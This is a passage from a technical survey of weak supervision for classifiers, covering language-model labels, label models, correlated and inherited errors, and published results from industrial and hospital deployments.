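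In the candidate version, Xia and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for all plausible classes instead of one. On TREC, the candidates included the correct class for 89% of the training questions, compared with 71% when GPT-3.5 gave only one class. The end model starts by weighting an example's candidates equally, then shifts weight toward those it predicts are more likely as it learns from other examples. It labeled 79.7% of the TREC training questions correctly, compared with 71.0% when GPT-3.5 chose from its own candidates. The improvement therefore came from training across many examples, not just from the longer list.

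A better prompt can improve accuracy about as much as an end model does. On RCT, adding explanations to the examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 68.5%, slightly above the ordinary end model's 67.7%. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a stronger labeler would probably leave fewer mistakes for RoBERTa to correct.

### Two studies from 2026 without a clear gain

Kurniawan and colleagues used Llama's labels for 11,451 posts to train four existing small language models pretrained on security text. These end models had F1 scores of 92.4 to 93.3, and Llama had 92.3. The scores come from two different samples of 400 posts, and at that size each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. They don't report Llama's score on the test posts, although labeling them would have cost less than two cents. The end models appear to match Llama, but the study doesn't show that any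 of them beat it.

The same four models scored 93.5 to 95.4 when trained on 1,497 human labels. They scored about three points lower when trained on the same number of labels from Llama, and training on all 11,451 of Llama's labels made up part of the difference.

In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tested whether a language model's labels could extend a small expert-labeled set. Their classifier reads a description of a software vulnerability and ranks the techniques an attacker might use. They trained it on about 1,000 vulnerabilities with expert labels, then added as many as 984 labeled by a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Qwen took about 1.4 minutes to label each vulnerability on a server with two high-end GPUs.

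The added labels brought no reliable improvement. The classifier's top five suggestions included 67.3% of the experts' techniques when it was trained on expert labels only, and 65.1% with all 984 additions. Macro-averaged F1, which gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones, fell from 17.7 to 15.1. The labeler was no stronger than the end model even before the labels were added. Its F1 against the experts was 39.2, while a classifier trained only on expert labels scored about 41.

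Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reached this result after two wrong ones. In a single pair of runs, the added labels appeared to lower the top-five score from 68.3% to 63.3%. In averages over five runs, they appeared to raise it from 64.1% to 67.0%. That gain vanished when Bonhomme and Dulaunoy repeated the comparison and the classifier without added labels scored 68.2%. In each run, they had kept whichever of 40 versions of the classifier scored best on 119 test examples, so luck affected every score. They now use separate validation data to choose the version.

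Language-model labels help some classifiers that have few clean labels. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), adding them to a small labeled set reduced the average error by 5.1 points, and a more elaborate training method reduced it by another 4.3. Like Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's comparison, this one uses a baseline classifier trained without the added labels, so it does not show that the end model was more accurate than those labels.

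### Why agreement can mislead

When one language model answers five versions of the same prompt, its errors are correlated. Suppose each prompt gives the right class 80% of the time and the two classes are equally common. If all five answers match, a label model that assumes independent errors would put the odds that they are right at 1,024 to 1 (4⁵). If all five prompts fail on the same examples, the true odds are 4 to 1. In that case the label model also overestimates each prompt's accuracy, as it does with duplicated rules.

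Using several language models only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also reports errors shared between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though from only 46 questions.

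Prompts about different aspects of an example provide more independent evidence than rewordings of the same prompt. Smith and colleagues found that T0++ made fewer shared errors across its prompts than the GPT-3 models did. In *SALUS*, where the labeling functions use evidence from language-model agents, votes from different categories of function had an average correlation of only 0.081. This low correlation makes near-copies unlikely, but it doesn't measure how often the functions are wrong together, which requires some clean labels.

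Labels on which several language models agree can still be good enough for training. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of accounting rules, compared training on 4,930 text pairs that three language models labeled unanimously with training on 1,616 pairs labeled by people. Neither set gave reliably better results. The comparison doesn't show how many of the unanimous labels were wrong.

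### Using the language model as the classifier

A team that can send every new example to a current language model may not need an end model. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared language models with trained classifiers at detecting anxiety in social media posts. Without training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.6 and GPT-5.6-luna scored 80.6. After training on the dataset's labels, BERT scored 82.4 and MentalBERT, a version for mental-health text, scored 83.1. Removing keywords from the posts lowered both BERT models' scores by about 13 points and GPT-5.6-luna's by 8.6, so the trained models depended more on those words.

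Smaller language models are less suitable replacements. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, the best general-purpose language model, with 12 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 67, while one with a billion parameters scored 36.

Rules written by a strong language model don't capture all of its ability either. On AG News, GPT-3.5 labeled 87.2% of the test articles correctly with no examples in its prompt. EXPONA's end model, which used rules from the newer GPT-4.1 and 1,800 hand-labeled articles, had an F1 of 82.7. The test samples and measures differ, but it makes sense to test the language model as a direct labeler before using it to generate rules.

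The main reason to use a small end model is that it costs less to run than a language model. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that trained models from the BERT family were often at least as accurate as prompted language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Those models had labeled training data for each task, so an end model trained on a language model's labels may not do as well. At 4 cents per 1,000 posts, labeling a million posts a day with a language model would cost about $40 daily, and long documents or a more expensive model could cost far more. A small classifier can also run on a team's own computers, which matters for Bonhomme and Dulaunoy because some vulnerability reports must stay confidential.

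## Errors that the end model learns from its sources

Sources that share mistakes, such as several prompts for one language model, can mislead both the label model and the end model. The label model may treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give them too much weight. The end model may then learn the shared mistake if something in its input predicts where the mistake occurs. A better label model helps only if some other source votes correctly on the affected examples.

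### Five copies against five good rules

Ratner and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2017. Of ten labeling functions, five always vote together and are right 50% of the time. The other five are right 99% of the time and err independently. A label model that assumes all errors are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and the other five at 50%.

To see why, suppose the classes are equally common and all ten functions vote on every example. If the copies were perfect and the others were guessing, each observed set of votes would have a probability of ½ × (½)⁵ = 1/64. With the true accuracies, the five copies are each 50% accurate and the label model treats their agreement as luck, so even the most likely set of votes has a probability of 0.95/64. The wrong accuracies fit every example better, so collecting more data doesn't help.

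The pseudolabels are then the copies' votes, which are right half the time and marked as certain. Majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right on about 74% of examples, or on more than 99.9% if the five copies counted as one vote.

The votes alone can show that the functions' errors aren't independent. If two functions err independently, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate equals the product of their edges, where a function's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate. For any four independent functions A, B, C and D, the difference for A and B times the difference for C and D should therefore equal the difference for A and C times the difference for B and D. If A and B are copies and C and D are good functions, the first product is 1 × 0.96 and the second is 0 × 0, so the errors can't be independent. This check doesn't show which group is right, but hand-labeling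 ten examples on which the groups disagree would almost certainly settle it.

Dependencies between labeling functions are milder in practice. Ratner and colleagues saw users write several variations of one text pattern, run the same rule on a sentence and on the dictionary forms of its words, or consult databases with overlapping contents.

### Learning which rules depend on each other

A label model can avoid counting the same evidence twice by including a parameter for a pair of labeling functions. This parameter measures how often the two functions vote alike beyond what the true class explains. Users find it hard to identify which pairs need a parameter, and those pairs change as users edit their functions. Including every pair is slow. With 100 functions there are 4,950 pairs, and fitting them all on 10,000 examples took about 45 minutes.

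Snorkel instead selects pairs with the method from *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017). The method predicts each function's votes from the other functions' votes, averaging over the unknown true class, and a penalty sets weak links between functions to zero. Selecting pairs among 100 functions takes 15 seconds. Lowering the selection threshold adds pairs, and Ratner and colleagues recommend stopping just before the number of pairs rises sharply.

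They tried this on 125 rules that participants in a user study had written for the Spouses task, many of them presumably redundant. At the recommended threshold, the merged labels had an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's rules alone, and fitting took 8 minutes. No other threshold gave an F1 more than a point higher, and fitting at a much lower one took 57 minutes. On CDR, the gain was only 0.7 points, and adding further pairs eventually made the labels worse. All these scores are for the merged labels, not for end models.

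*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) needs fewer examples than earlier methods to find the dependencies, but it assumes that dependent labeling functions form separate groups linked only through the true class. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017) introduced Coral, which analyzes the labeling functions' code to find which inputs they share. Two functions that both use the area of a heart valve, for example, are likely to err together. In simulations, Coral and the vote-based method did about equally well when dependencies were between pairs of functions. When dependencies involved more functions at once, the vote-based method did worse than Coral, even with more data.

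Modeling a dependency that isn't there also does harm. Two good rules agree often because both are usually right. If the label model attributes their agreement to a dependency, the agreement no longer counts as evidence that either rule is accurate. Two agreeing votes from independent rules that are each 90% accurate should give odds of 81 to 1, but treating them as one vote gives only 9 to 1. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) derives bounds on the error from modeling too many dependencies and finds that this error can be substantial even when the chosen structure looks sensible.

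When there are only a few sources, they may not provide enough independent evidence for any of these methods. *Optimizing What We Trust* (2026) describes this problem for a small group of language-model annotators labeling Arabic text, a task in which the labels are also subjective. Its method uses the annotators' stated reasons and confidence to select which annotations to train on, and puts less emphasis on merging votes.

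### Rules that are accurate on only part of the data

A label model that assigns each rule a single accuracy can give votes the wrong weight even when the rules are independent. Suppose the "incredible" rule votes positive on 1,000 film reviews. It is right on 90% of the 800 that contain no negation and on 40% of the 200 that do, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A label model that uses only this overall figure gives every vote 4 to 1 odds of being correct. The correct odds are 9 to 1 without a negation and 2 to 3 with one, so a positive vote on a review with a negation is evidence that the review is negative.

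*Socratic Learning* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2016) uses the end model to find such subgroups. After the usual two stages, it compares the label model's labels with the end model's predictions and looks for features that predict where the two differ. It selects the best few using a regression that penalizes the number of features. The label model then estimates an accuracy for each rule that depends on whether those features are present, and the end model is retrained on the new labels. Unlike WeaSEL's encoder, this label model can treat a rule's vote as evidence for the opposite label.

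One rule for finding diseases in medical abstracts rejected any candidate with the word "anesthesia" nearby. Socratic learning selected the phrase "induction of" as a sign that the rule was less accurate. Biomedical experts agreed, because "induction of anesthesia" is typical of surgical reports, which often name real diseases. On CDR, rules that look for "induce" or "associated" were more reliable when the word "toxicity" appeared.

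Using the separate accuracies raised the end model's score by 0.9 to 3.3 points across six combinations of task and end model. The paper's headline figure, a 56% reduction in error, refers to the reduction in the gap to hand labels. On CDR with logistic regression, that gap shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.6. Scores on the two medical tasks rose by up to another 1.15 points when experts revised their own rules after seeing the selected features.

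Adding more than two or three features made the results worse, so the user has to decide when to stop. Varma and colleagues used a development set to decide, and suggest monitoring the agreement between the label model and the end model when there are no clean labels. Rising agreement is weak evidence of improvement, since agreement would also rise if the label model learned the end model's mistakes. The method also misses any mistake that the end model has learned exactly from a rule, because the two models then don't disagree.

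### Training for the worst plausible labels

*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) does not try to estimate which rules are right. It gives the example of a rule that identifies diabetic patients by obesity. An end model trained on this rule learns to detect obesity, and adding a rule based on high blood pressure may not help, because the two conditions tend to occur together.

Their method takes an upper limit on each rule's error rate and considers every labeling of the training data that respects all the limits. It looks for the end model that does best against the least favorable labeling:

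minimize over end models [ maximum over labelings *y* of error(end model, *y*) ], where error(rule *j*, *y*) ≤ *b*ⱼ for every rule *j*.

If the limits are correct, the true labels are among those considered, so the worst-case error is an upper bound on the end model's true error on the training data. Adding an exact copy of a rule changes nothing, because the copy imposes the same limit. In a test with one good rule and repeated copies of a bad one, the end model's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while a classifier trained on the average of the votes became steadily less accurate.

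On 11 two-class tasks with three rules each, the method averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for training on the average vote, and it did better on all but one task. With every limit set to 30% instead of the measured error rate, it still averaged 80.8%. The rules also depended on hand-labeled data, because they were single-feature classifiers trained on it.

The exception was classifying fetal heart recordings, where one rule was 94.6% accurate by itself but the new method reached only 80.3%, even when that rule was its only source. Results with a single rule are generally hard to interpret. On photos of dresses and sneakers, the method reached 99.8% from one rule that was only 51% accurate. The worst-case argument can't explain that result, because a limit that loose permits almost any labeling.

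The method also doesn't protect against a mistake that every rule makes. Suppose there is only one rule, and it is wrong on at most 20% of patients. An end model that copies the rule has a worst-case error of 20%. If the end model differs from the rule on 10% of patients, its worst-case error rises to 30%, because the rule could be right on those patients and both could be wrong on another 20%. A flexible end model therefore minimizes its worst-case error by copying the rule, including the obesity mistake.

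### Which errors the end model inherits

Whether the end model repeats a mistake depends on its features. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for an end model that fits a linear formula to fixed features by minimizing squared error, with unlimited unlabeled data. They split a source's error into two parts. The inherited part is the best prediction of the error that the same kind of linear formula could make from the end model's features. The rest is the filtered part, which the end model can't reproduce. Then

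source's squared error = inherited part + filtered part,

end model's squared error = inherited part + clean-label error,

gain = filtered part − clean-label error,

where the clean-label error is what the same end model would get wrong even after training on perfect labels. The end model beats its source if it filters out more error than its own limitations add.

In the film-review example, the bag-of-words model learns the "incredible" rule's mistakes, while the SentenceBERT classifier should filter out more of them. Lang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their expansion theorems, which rely on neighboring examples.

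A source's total error doesn't determine how good the end model will be. In Li and Cai's example, two sources have squared errors of 8 and 2, for an average of 5, and the clean-label error is 2. The table shows the squared error of an end model trained on each source alone.

| Where the errors fall | Trained on the source with error 8 | Trained on the source with error 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
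| Large error filtered, small error inherited | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Large error inherited, small error filtered | 10 | 2 | 6 |

In the first row, the end model trained on the less accurate source performs better. The end models outperform their sources by 2 on average in the first row and underperform them by 1 in the second.

The same effect complicates the choice of weights. Weights that minimize the error of the merged labels can give almost no weight to a source with large errors that the end model filters out, even though the end model should rely on that source. Li and Cai prove that the avoidable part of the end model's error can then be any number of times larger than with the best weights. Maximizing the gain is no better, because it favors sources with a lot of error to filter out. If no weight is negative, the largest gain always comes from a single source.

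Regularization adds another term to the formula because a regularized end model makes systematic errors of its own. Suppose the true value is 1 and regularization makes the model predict half of each label it is trained on. Correct labels then lead it to predict 0.5, while a source that wrongly gives 2 leads it to the correct prediction of 1.

### Why unlabeled data can't show which case holds

If training on clean labels would leave the end model with no error, one can measure the gain without clean labels. Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that the gain then equals the average squared difference between the pseudolabels and the end model's predictions, which they called the misfit. If some error would remain even with clean labels, the misfit alone is not enough to measure the gain.

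Li and Cai show this with two cases that look identical without true labels. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The source returns 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The end model receives only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

| True value | Source's squared error | End model's squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

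The inputs, the pseudolabels and the end model are the same in both rows, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. For a second source, which returns −2*u* + *z* − *v*, the gains in the two rows are swapped. The best weights for the two sources are 5/8 and 3/8 in one row and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

Assuming that the sources err independently doesn't settle the question. Li and Cai also consider the condition that each source's error is unrelated to the predictions of end models trained on the other sources. With three or more sources, this condition leaves only one unknown to estimate before choosing the weights, but it still doesn't show whether any end model beats its labels.

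The missing information is small, however. For squared loss, the gain is

average of (pseudolabel)² − average of (prediction)² − 2 · average of [true value · (pseudolabel − prediction)],

and only the last term requires clean labels. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to get the sign of every gain right in 90% of runs. About 100 to 110 were enough when the questions were duplicates, however many there were. When they were independent, the number rose from 175 for two questions to 749 for 256.

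These results assume squared loss and a linear end model with fixed features and settings. They cover ridge regression on a frozen pretrained representation, but not the usual fine-tuning of a language model, where the features change during training. The paper's experiments all use synthetic data. In one constructed set of sources with structured errors, the sources' accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with their usefulness to the end model, but nobody has measured how often real labeling functions behave this way.

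### Whether pretrained models pick up keyword rules

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) mainly compares weak supervision with training on a few clean labels, but one experiment tests what a fine-tuned model learns from rule-based labels, a case the linear theory doesn't cover. The researchers used these labels to fine-tune three versions of RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words. Throughout training, they scored each version on the test set against both the true labels and the labels the rules would give.

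The versions with little pretraining fitted the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. Early in training, the fully pretrained version matched the true labels better than the rules' labels, although it was trained only on the latter. With further training it moved toward the rules' labels. The 10-million-word version has the same architecture as the full one, so pretraining, not size, explains the difference between them.

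Pretraining delays the end model's copying of the rules but does not prevent it. The end model's advantage depends on stopping training in time, and held-out pseudolabels are a poor guide to when to stop.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how clean examples correct such mistakes. They trained a model on pseudolabels and then on a small clean set, varying the share of clean examples whose true label matched the pseudolabel. A share of around 50% worked best. Above 70%, performance dropped substantially, presumably because examples that confirm the rules also reinforce their mistakes. Clean sets in which every example contradicted its pseudolabel still worked fairly well on most datasets, though not on TREC.

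A random sample may therefore contain too few examples with wrong pseudolabels. If the pseudolabels are 80% accurate, a team has to hand-label about 250 examples to find 50 with wrong pseudolabels. The team would probably find more of them per hand label by choosing examples where the rules conflict or where the end model disagrees with the pseudolabel. But this selection will miss mistakes that all the rules and the end model share, so part of the sample should still be random.

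### Finding inherited errors

The simplest test compares the end model's errors where a rule is wrong with its errors elsewhere. Suppose a team has 200 hand-labeled negative reviews, 40 of which the "incredible" rule wrongly labels positive. If the end model labels 30 of those 40 positive but only 16 of the other 160, it repeats the rule's mistake 75% of the time, compared with an error rate of 10% on the other reviews. The same comparison is useful for other subgroups where a rule might fail, such as long reviews or X-rays from one hospital.

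Those 40 reviews may be harder, so the next step is to retrain the end model without the rule's votes. If the model still labels 28 of them positive, the rule probably didn't cause the errors, but if the number drops to eight, the rule caused most of them. Any near-copies of the rule have to be removed with it, because removing one of five copies still lets the end model learn the same mistake from the other four.

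*ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) turns this into a procedure that needs no clean labels. It leaves out some of the rules, trains a model on the rest, and compares the model's predictions with the votes of the omitted rules. It then re-estimates which class each rule indicates, using the examples on which these predictions are most reliable. If models trained without a "positive" rule mostly predict negative on its examples, that rule would then count less toward "positive". If all the rules make the same mistake, the models trained without any one of them will make it too, and detecting it requires clean labels.

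Teams with a few hundred clean labels can run a further check, suggested by Li and Cai's formula. They can train a small classifier on the end model's features to predict where the pseudolabels are wrong, then test it on labeled examples it hasn't seen. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the end model can probably learn those mistakes.

When there are many rules, retraining for each one is expensive. An influence function estimates the effect of a training item without retraining. If *g* is the slope of the loss on a test example with respect to the end model's parameters, *t* the slope of the training item's loss, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, the influence is

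−*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *t*.

An influence function ordinarily estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a training example were given more weight. A positive value means the loss would rise, so removing the training example should help. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits each training example's loss into one term per labeling function and class. With majority vote, the terms add up exactly to the original loss. For other label models, the paper uses an approximation. Summing the influences of the relevant terms gives the influence of a single vote, a whole labeling function or a training example.

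In one case, the end model classified a photo of a dog as a golf club. The labeling functions were image classifiers trained on other styles of picture. With both the Dawid–Skene and the Snorkel label models, the most influential training example was the same dog picture, mislabeled as a golf club. But the most influential labeling function depended on the label model. With one, it was the classifier trained on paintings, and with the other, it was the classifier trained on clip art, so the team would have to fix a different source in each case.

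Zhang and colleagues used the influences to find wrong votes on 13 datasets. They measured average precision, which is 1 if all the wrong votes rank ahead of the right ones. With majority vote, the best version of the method averaged 0.88. A nearest-neighbor classifier trained on the same clean validation labels averaged 0.64. Flagging votes that disagreed with the end model averaged 0.58, as one would expect if the end model had learned many of the wrong votes. With the other two label models, the method's best averages were 0.70 and 0.76, so its lead over the nearest-neighbor classifier was smaller.

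With majority vote, removing the harmful terms and retraining lowered the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, while removing whole training examples lowered it to 0.66. Most of the improvement from removing terms came from the image datasets. On IMDb, the loss fell only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The main experiments used logistic regression on fixed features, which keeps the matrix *H* manageable. The method also needs clean validation labels, because if they came from the same rules, votes that cause the model to learn the rules' mistakes would look helpful.

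## Results from industrial, medical and scientific deployments

Few published accounts of real projects report separate scores for the end model and its label model. Researchers at Google, Intel and Stanford have reported both scores for text classifiers. There are also separate scores for the medical imaging studies and for Snorkel's chemistry and pain-level tasks, which Ratner and colleagues took from collaborations with the US Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

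### Google's Snorkel DryBell

Snorkel DryBell is a version of Snorkel built for Google's data and computing systems. Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe labeling functions that draw on resources the company already had. One runs a general-purpose language-processing model on a text and votes "not about celebrities" if the model finds no people's names. Others use a topic model or look up translations of keywords in Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts.

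Many such resources are too slow, expensive or private to use on every live request, so DryBell runs them offline on the unlabeled training data. The end model uses only features that are available when it answers live requests. It therefore learns to approximate the slow or private resources from fast, available ones, much as an X-ray classifier learns from reports that new patients don't have yet.

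One task was to find content on a particular topic, and another was to find content about a category of products. Both used logistic regression as the end model. The table gives F1 as a percentage of the score the same classifier achieved when trained on the hand-labeled development set.

| Task | Labeling functions | Unlabeled examples | Label model | End model | End model without the offline-only rules |
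|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 684,000 | 93.9% | 117.5% | 86.1% |
| Product | 8 | 6.5 million | 102.7% | 105.2% | 62.5% |

On the topic task, the end model had higher precision and recall than the label model. On the product task, it had higher recall but somewhat lower precision, and F1 rose by only 2.4%. The end model would have been useful on the product task even if it had only matched the label model, because the label model needs resources that can't run live.

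The average improvement of 52% in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the last two columns, so it measures the gain from adding the offline-only rules, not the end model's gain over its labels.

Bach and colleagues also trained the classifier on increasing numbers of hand labels. It needed about 80,000 to match the DryBell model on the topic task and about 12,000 on the product task.

The size of the gain is hard to judge without published absolute scores. The end model's lead on the topic task would be about 5 points if the baseline F1 was 20, and 14 points if it was 60. The test sets were also small for such rare classes, with about 95 positives for the topic and 190 for the product. The product gain could easily be chance.

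A third task, classifying events in real time, used 140 labeling sources. Bach and colleagues compared its end model only with one trained on labels that were positive whenever any source voted positive, so the result can't show whether either model outperformed the labels it was trained on.

### Rare business events at Intel

Intel's sales staff wanted to find tweets about their customers' partnerships, product launches and mergers. Only about 0.05% of the tweets about customers were relevant. *Osprey* (Bringer, Israeli and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which business experts enter keywords in a spreadsheet and software turns them into labeling functions. An ordinary Snorkel pipeline had an F1 below 10 on the natural mix of tweets, so the team built a more balanced training set of about 80,000 unlabeled examples per event type. The end model was an LSTM.

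A conventional test set with 500 positives might have required a million hand labels. Bringer and colleagues instead ran each method on 390,000 examples and checked by hand only those that it gave a probability above 50%. This measures precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many relevant tweets every method missed.

The table shows the results for partnerships. The last row is Intel's older system, in which crowd workers checked the output of hand-tuned rules.

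| Method | Precision at 415 correct finds | Correct finds at 83.8% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Label model | 79.5% | 24 |
| One end model | 59.2% | 72 |
| Several end models combined | 74.7% | 257 |
| Several end models, filtered by the label model | 81.4% | 394 |
| Older rules and crowd workers | 83.8% | 415 |

When the models were compared at 415 relevant tweets found, the label model was more precise than the individual end models. When the required precision was slightly higher, the combined end models found over ten times as many relevant tweets as the label model. A likely reason is that the label model can't rank tweets with identical votes, so raising its cutoff removes whole groups of them at once.

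The best automatic method used the end models' scores but rejected every tweet to which the label model gave a probability of 50% or less, so it can't find any tweet that the rules reject. Its advantage over the label model comes entirely from sorting the tweets that the rules accepted, which is pseudolabel correction without coverage expansion.

Osprey's reported gain of 18.5 precision points is its average lead over an LSTM trained on hand labels. Compared with the older system, which combined rules with crowd workers, Osprey was more precise on product launches but less precise on partnerships and mergers.

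### Clinical notes at Stanford

Trove is a system for finding medical terms in text. Most of its labeling functions look up words in existing medical dictionaries, and experts can add rules. In *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records* (2021), Fries, Steinberg and colleagues first tested it on six public benchmark tasks, with training sets of 100 to 500 documents. The end model was BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. The table gives F1 scores using both dictionaries and expert rules, except for the last two tasks, which used only expert rules.

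| Task | Labeling functions | Majority vote | Label model | End model | BioBERT with hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 31 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Diseases | 22 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| Disorders in clinical notes | 36 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| Drugs in clinical notes | 27 | 82.2 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| Whether a disorder is negated | 17 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 96.1 |
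| When an event happened | 27 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 |

The end model beat majority vote by an average of 5.0 points and the label model by 1.5. When Fries and colleagues used dictionaries alone on the first four tasks, the end model beat the label model by 0.3 points. They conclude that the label model may be enough for teams without powerful hardware, since it trains orders of magnitude faster.

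In March 2020, Trove began processing a daily feed of notes from Stanford's emergency departments. One task was to find symptoms and disorders in the notes of patients tested for COVID-19. On 20 hand-labeled notes, the label model scored 73.4 and the end model 72.6. A BioBERT model trained on hand-labeled notes from another hospital scored 71.1. The Trove paper reports that weak supervision beat this model by 2.3 points, which is the label model's margin. The end model's margin was 1.5 points.

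The other task was to find statements that a patient had been exposed to someone with COVID-19. The end model scored 80.4, while majority vote and the label model both scored 75.2. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 55 true mentions, of which the rules found 38 with eight false alarms and the end model found 41 with six. The end model probably learned something beyond the rules, but five changed decisions are little evidence of how much.

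### Hospital studies from 2026

Two recent studies used real hospital records, although neither describes a system in routine use. In *Scalable Identification of Clinically Relevant Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Documents*, Al-Garadi, Davis and colleagues (2026) wanted to find notes relevant to COPD, a chronic lung disease. Their rules labeled notes using the diagnosis codes Vanderbilt University Medical Center had recorded for each visit. They trained the end model, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), on 10,000 notes labeled this way.

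On 223 notes that clinicians had labeled, the codes had an F1 of 50 and the end model had an F1 of 80. Calling every note relevant would also give an F1 of 80, because 149 of the notes were relevant. The end model correctly flagged 128 relevant notes, compared with 57 for the codes, but it also wrongly flagged 47 of the 74 irrelevant notes, compared with 24 for the codes. Al-Garadi and colleagues had chosen a cutoff that favored recall, using 84 other hand-labeled notes.

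One of their lower-scoring models, a random forest that relied mainly on each note's length after file compression, is better evidence of a gain. It found 45% of the relevant notes and correctly rejected 74% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 38% and 68% for the codes. The codes seem to have been a very weak baseline, since a model based mainly on such a crude feature beat them on both measures.

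*Automatic identification of diagnosis from hospital discharge letters* (Torri, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 33,176 Italian letters about children, 335 of whom had bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The researchers' software extracted the diagnosis section of each letter, grouped similar diagnoses and labeled each group by keywords. The researchers then trained an Italian language model on the full letters. The model had an F1 of 78.1, compared with 70.7 for applying the keywords directly to the diagnosis sections.

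The grouped labels used to train the model are a harder baseline. Torri and colleagues report the size of each group and its share of true cases. I estimate from these figures that the labels had an F1 of about 80, so the end model roughly matched them. In a second set of letters, with 97 cases of bronchitis, the labels had an estimated F1 of about 71, and the end model scored 78.0.

The end model did not depend entirely on the diagnosis sections used to produce its labels. When Torri and colleagues deleted those sections, its F1 on bronchiolitis fell only from 78.1 to 73.9.

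However, the published scores for bronchiolitis are not very consistent with each other. Only 1% of the letters are positive. At that rate, a model with the reported precision and recall should have an AUC of about 89 even if it ranked the letters below its cutoff at random, but the reported AUC is 77.7.

### Scores that can't show a gain over the rules

Apple's Overton system supports several products, including some that answer factual questions. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reports 40% to 82% fewer errors than the earlier systems in four products, where weak supervision provided 80% to 99% of the training labels. The system also changed the models and trained them on several tasks at once, so the improvement can't be credited to weak supervision alone. The paper doesn't report a separate score for the merged labels.

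Two other experiments by Ré and colleagues are more informative about end models. Increasing the training data from about 30,000 examples to a million raised scores by more than 12% on two tasks and by 5% on a third. Adding BERT mostly changed scores by less than 2%, and an early advantage on one task disappeared as the training set grew. A pretrained model may matter less with a million training examples than it did with a few thousand film reviews. However, Ré and colleagues disguised the tasks and gave only relative scores.

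*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* describes how LinkedIn's job search uses ten rules to identify irrelevant results. One rule checks whether a job is more than one seniority level away from the user's. Training the search model on the rules' merged labels improved its ranking score by 34% to 42% when those labels also served as the correct answers, but a model can score well on this test by copying the labels' mistakes. The ranking score fell by 1% to 2% when measured by users' clicks and applications, although people also click on irrelevant jobs. LinkedIn tested the label model on about 900 hand-labeled results, and testing the search model on them would have been a more direct comparison.

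### Who made the measurements

The people who evaluated each system had also helped to build it. Bach, Ratner and Ré, three of Snorkel's developers, worked on DryBell. Ratner and Ré also worked on Osprey, Ré led the Overton paper, and Fries had worked on Snorkel before Trove. The Snorkel project has since become a company, Snorkel AI, that sells a commercial platform, as O'Reilly's *Introduction to Weak Supervision* notes. The company presents the Google work as a "customer story".

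The results may be correct, but outsiders can't check most of them. Google and Apple withheld absolute scores, and Intel couldn't share its tweets. Companies also have little reason to publish a project in which the end model did worse than the rules, so the published gains are probably larger than typical ones. The unfavorable results deserve more trust, because the Osprey and Trove teams had nothing to gain from showing that their label models sometimes beat their end models.

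### Changing definitions and private data

A company may redefine its classes at any time, which benchmarks usually don't do. Google expanded the category in its product task to include accessories and parts, which made many existing hand labels wrong. With labeling functions, a team can edit the affected rules, relabel the data automatically and retrain the model.

Bringer and colleagues estimated that changing a definition at Intel took two to three weeks of extra tuning with the older rules or with hand labels, while an expert could build a whole Osprey model in one to two weeks. The estimate comes from three analysts in the same business group as Osprey's developers.

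Privacy can matter more than labeling costs. Ré and colleagues report that some Apple products had no hand-labeled training data, only hand-labeled validation data. Hospitals can share labeling rules without sharing patients' records. At Stanford, nearly all the rules for finding disorders came from work on other hospitals' notes, and the team added only a dictionary of COVID-19 terms.

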